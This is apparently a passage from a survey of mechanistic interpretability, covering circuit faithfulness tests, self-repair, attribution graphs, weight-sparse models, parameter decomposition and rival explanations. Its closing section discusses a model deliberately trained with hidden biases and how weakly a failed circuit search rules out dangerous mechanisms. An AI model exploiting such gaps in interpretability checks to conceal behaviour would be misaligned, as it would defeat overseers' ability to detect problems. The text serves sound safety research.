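The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which makes the circuit 87% faithful. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. The circuit also looked complete when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, they found a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the model's original score.

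The circuit helped Wang and colleagues construct inputs that the model gets wrong. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the correct answer, as well. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

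### Backup heads and apparent repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. A researcher who relied on ablation alone could have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that one layer compensates for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout taught the model they studied to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in many later layers of several models, on ordinary text as well as special test sentences. The amount of repair varied between heads.

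Some of this repair may be an illusion. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the score, and a few opposing heads subtract half of whatever the name movers add. The total is 2. Removing the name movers loses 4, but the opposing heads then have nothing to subtract, so the total falls by only 2. Half the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other component has taken over the name movers' job. In GPT-2, two heads that normally push against the right name account for 39% of the repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that the opposition already exists in the intact model and doesn't arise in response to damage.

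A better search can also find real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the name movers first and then measures how much more each remaining head matters. Ordinary ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. The new method did so 94% of the time. But it requires knowing which heads to remove first, and trying every combination would take many tests. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models have many more heads.

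### Attribution graphs

Many attention heads, like single units, are polysemantic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead built circuits from features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers first trained a replacement model, with up to 30 million features, for the language model's MLPs, the layers that process each word separately. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects another. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs a layer's activations.

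*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a smaller model. The best replacement chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a test that left out prompts the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a single prompt, the team therefore adds "error nodes" that make up the exact difference between the two models, and copies the original's attention patterns. The corrected version always gives the original's answer, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanation is right.

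An attribution graph shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and together these two groups favour "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled the groups first and then intervened on the original model:

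| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

This is good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas. The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

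The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew the published cases from that quarter. Even the published cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. When someone asked for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

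Because the attention patterns are copied, the graphs also don't explain them. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why an attention head selected that word, which is the central part of the induction circuit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

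Graphs also have to be small enough to read. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features rather than errors, so it differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness.

Researchers have since applied the method to models that handle images as well as text, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary results suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

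### Models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing every activation outside the circuit with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

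One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark, and the second as a value to copy its type. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The parts that do this work have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect all of them.

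Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Because the average also depends on the length of the text, a long nested list can produce a lower average than a short flat one. One opening bracket among 5 tokens gives an average of 0.2, while two among 20 tokens give 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists caused this error in the sparse model and in similarly capable ordinary models.

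These are some of the most legible circuits found in a language model. But Gao and colleagues chose the three they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day to interpret. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to be as efficient.

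The team therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, which wasn't true of ordinary models.

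### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of an ordinary model without retraining it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction in its output (u). A second network estimates which pieces matter for each word. Training favours using as few pieces as possible, but the model must still work without the pieces estimated to be unimportant.

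Removing all the pieces judged unimportant together would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to an answer and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the answer by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the model's output to stay roughly the same when any combination of these pieces is removed, fully or partly. They can't try every combination, so they test random ones and search for the most damaging ones.

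The team applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 9,972 pieces in use, an average of 205 mattered for any one word, which is only about 2% but still a lot for a person to follow. Many pieces had understandable roles, some of them spread over several attention heads, and the team used what it learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

With only the important pieces active, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about as poor as the original model after 8% to 12% of its training. Searching for damaging combinations of the pieces labelled unimportant made the predictions much worse. Their KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such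 searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the results show that pieces labelled unimportant can still affect the output a great deal.

### Learning from examples in newer models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced a more general relative of the induction circuit in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A prompt might label several unpleasant experiences "bar" and several pleasant ones "foo", then ask for the label of a new sentence.

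In Qwen3-4B, about 20 "writer" heads record at each label whether the preceding sentence was pleasant or unpleasant. About 90 "reader" heads then compare the new sentence with those records and copy the matching label. Unlike the induction head, which matched a repeated word, these heads match a category. About two dozen other heads, called "brakes", make the most recent label less likely, which stops the model from just repeating it.

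To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept only certain heads active at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, and replaced the others' outputs with those from similar prompts. The scores are the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

| Heads kept | Score with symbols as labels | Score with rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 from the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
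| About 79 chosen at random | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 from an expanded circuit | 0.89 | 1.26 |

The 79 heads do something specific, but they reproduce only about half of the behaviour. The 189 heads outperform the whole model because many of the omitted heads make the right answer less likely. Outperforming the model also counts as a failure of faithfulness under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires the circuit to match the model.

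The results also depended on what replaced the missing heads. When Gao and Gao replaced them with average activations from ordinary text, an earlier 67-head version of the circuit scored no better than random heads or no heads at all.

Removing the most important head lowered the score by only 0.14, so no single head was essential. After the team removed 17 of the 20 readers, amplifying the other three recovered only part of the loss. The circuit is therefore legible as a set of roles, but many heads share each role. The same main roles appeared in all three models, though different heads filled them.

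### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute exclusive-or, and checked every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

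The team also started from two algorithms and looked for each in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that had to learn several tasks had fewer. This resembles degeneracy in the crab's ganglion, except that here many explanations fit a single network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler case of the problem, which intervention partly solves. A system copies its input X to two parts, A and B, and then outputs "A or B". A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1, while a circuit containing only B would output 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing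 only A, so the right explanation must include both.

More interventions can therefore eliminate some of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, and that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. But rival explanations also occur in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of ablating the same neurons also gave completely different results.

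*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares two faithful circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 20 of them shared, would score 20/180, or 11%. A low score is a problem for anyone who wants to know which connections a model uses, but it may matter less if both circuits carry out the same steps.

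Circuits can also change with the prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different wordings of the task with Mary and John produce systematically different circuits. It also cites growing evidence that models reuse components across tasks, so some of these differences may be variations on a shared mechanism.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three, where a perfect match would normally score 1. The drop does not clearly show a failure to transfer, because the circuit was already poor on the sentences it came from. A circuit found on a version of the task about letters scored 0.42 on the same two-person sentences, so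 the method may have missed a better circuit when it was run on those sentences.

### What a circuit can support in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Circuits can contribute to one by showing how a model produces a bad behaviour and how to change it. It is much harder to use them to show that the model has no other way to produce that behaviour.

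Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have odd biases, including a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But the graph showed several stronger routes to "chocolate" that didn't involve those features, so the model might still answer "chocolate" to a different question even with those features suppressed.

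Failing to find a dangerous circuit is also weak evidence if the method often misses things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an investigation would find it 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

If a model had a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and an investigation that would find it 99% of the time found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for attribution graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues think the graphs would very likely miss important computations. They say that if their present method finds no problems in a model, this should provide only a "very modest update" against the possibility that the model is dangerous.

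One way to get stronger evidence, which Gao and colleagues suggest, is to train sparse, bridged models on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, where a fuller explanation might be feasible. Another is to look for ways the supposedly irrelevant parts could matter, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in their search for damaging combinations. A safety team could do something similar after disabling a harmful circuit, by searching for prompts and activations that bring the behaviour back. If the search succeeds, the circuit wasn't the only route to the behaviour. A failed search is more reassuring the harder the team searched, but it doesn't guarantee that there is no other route.
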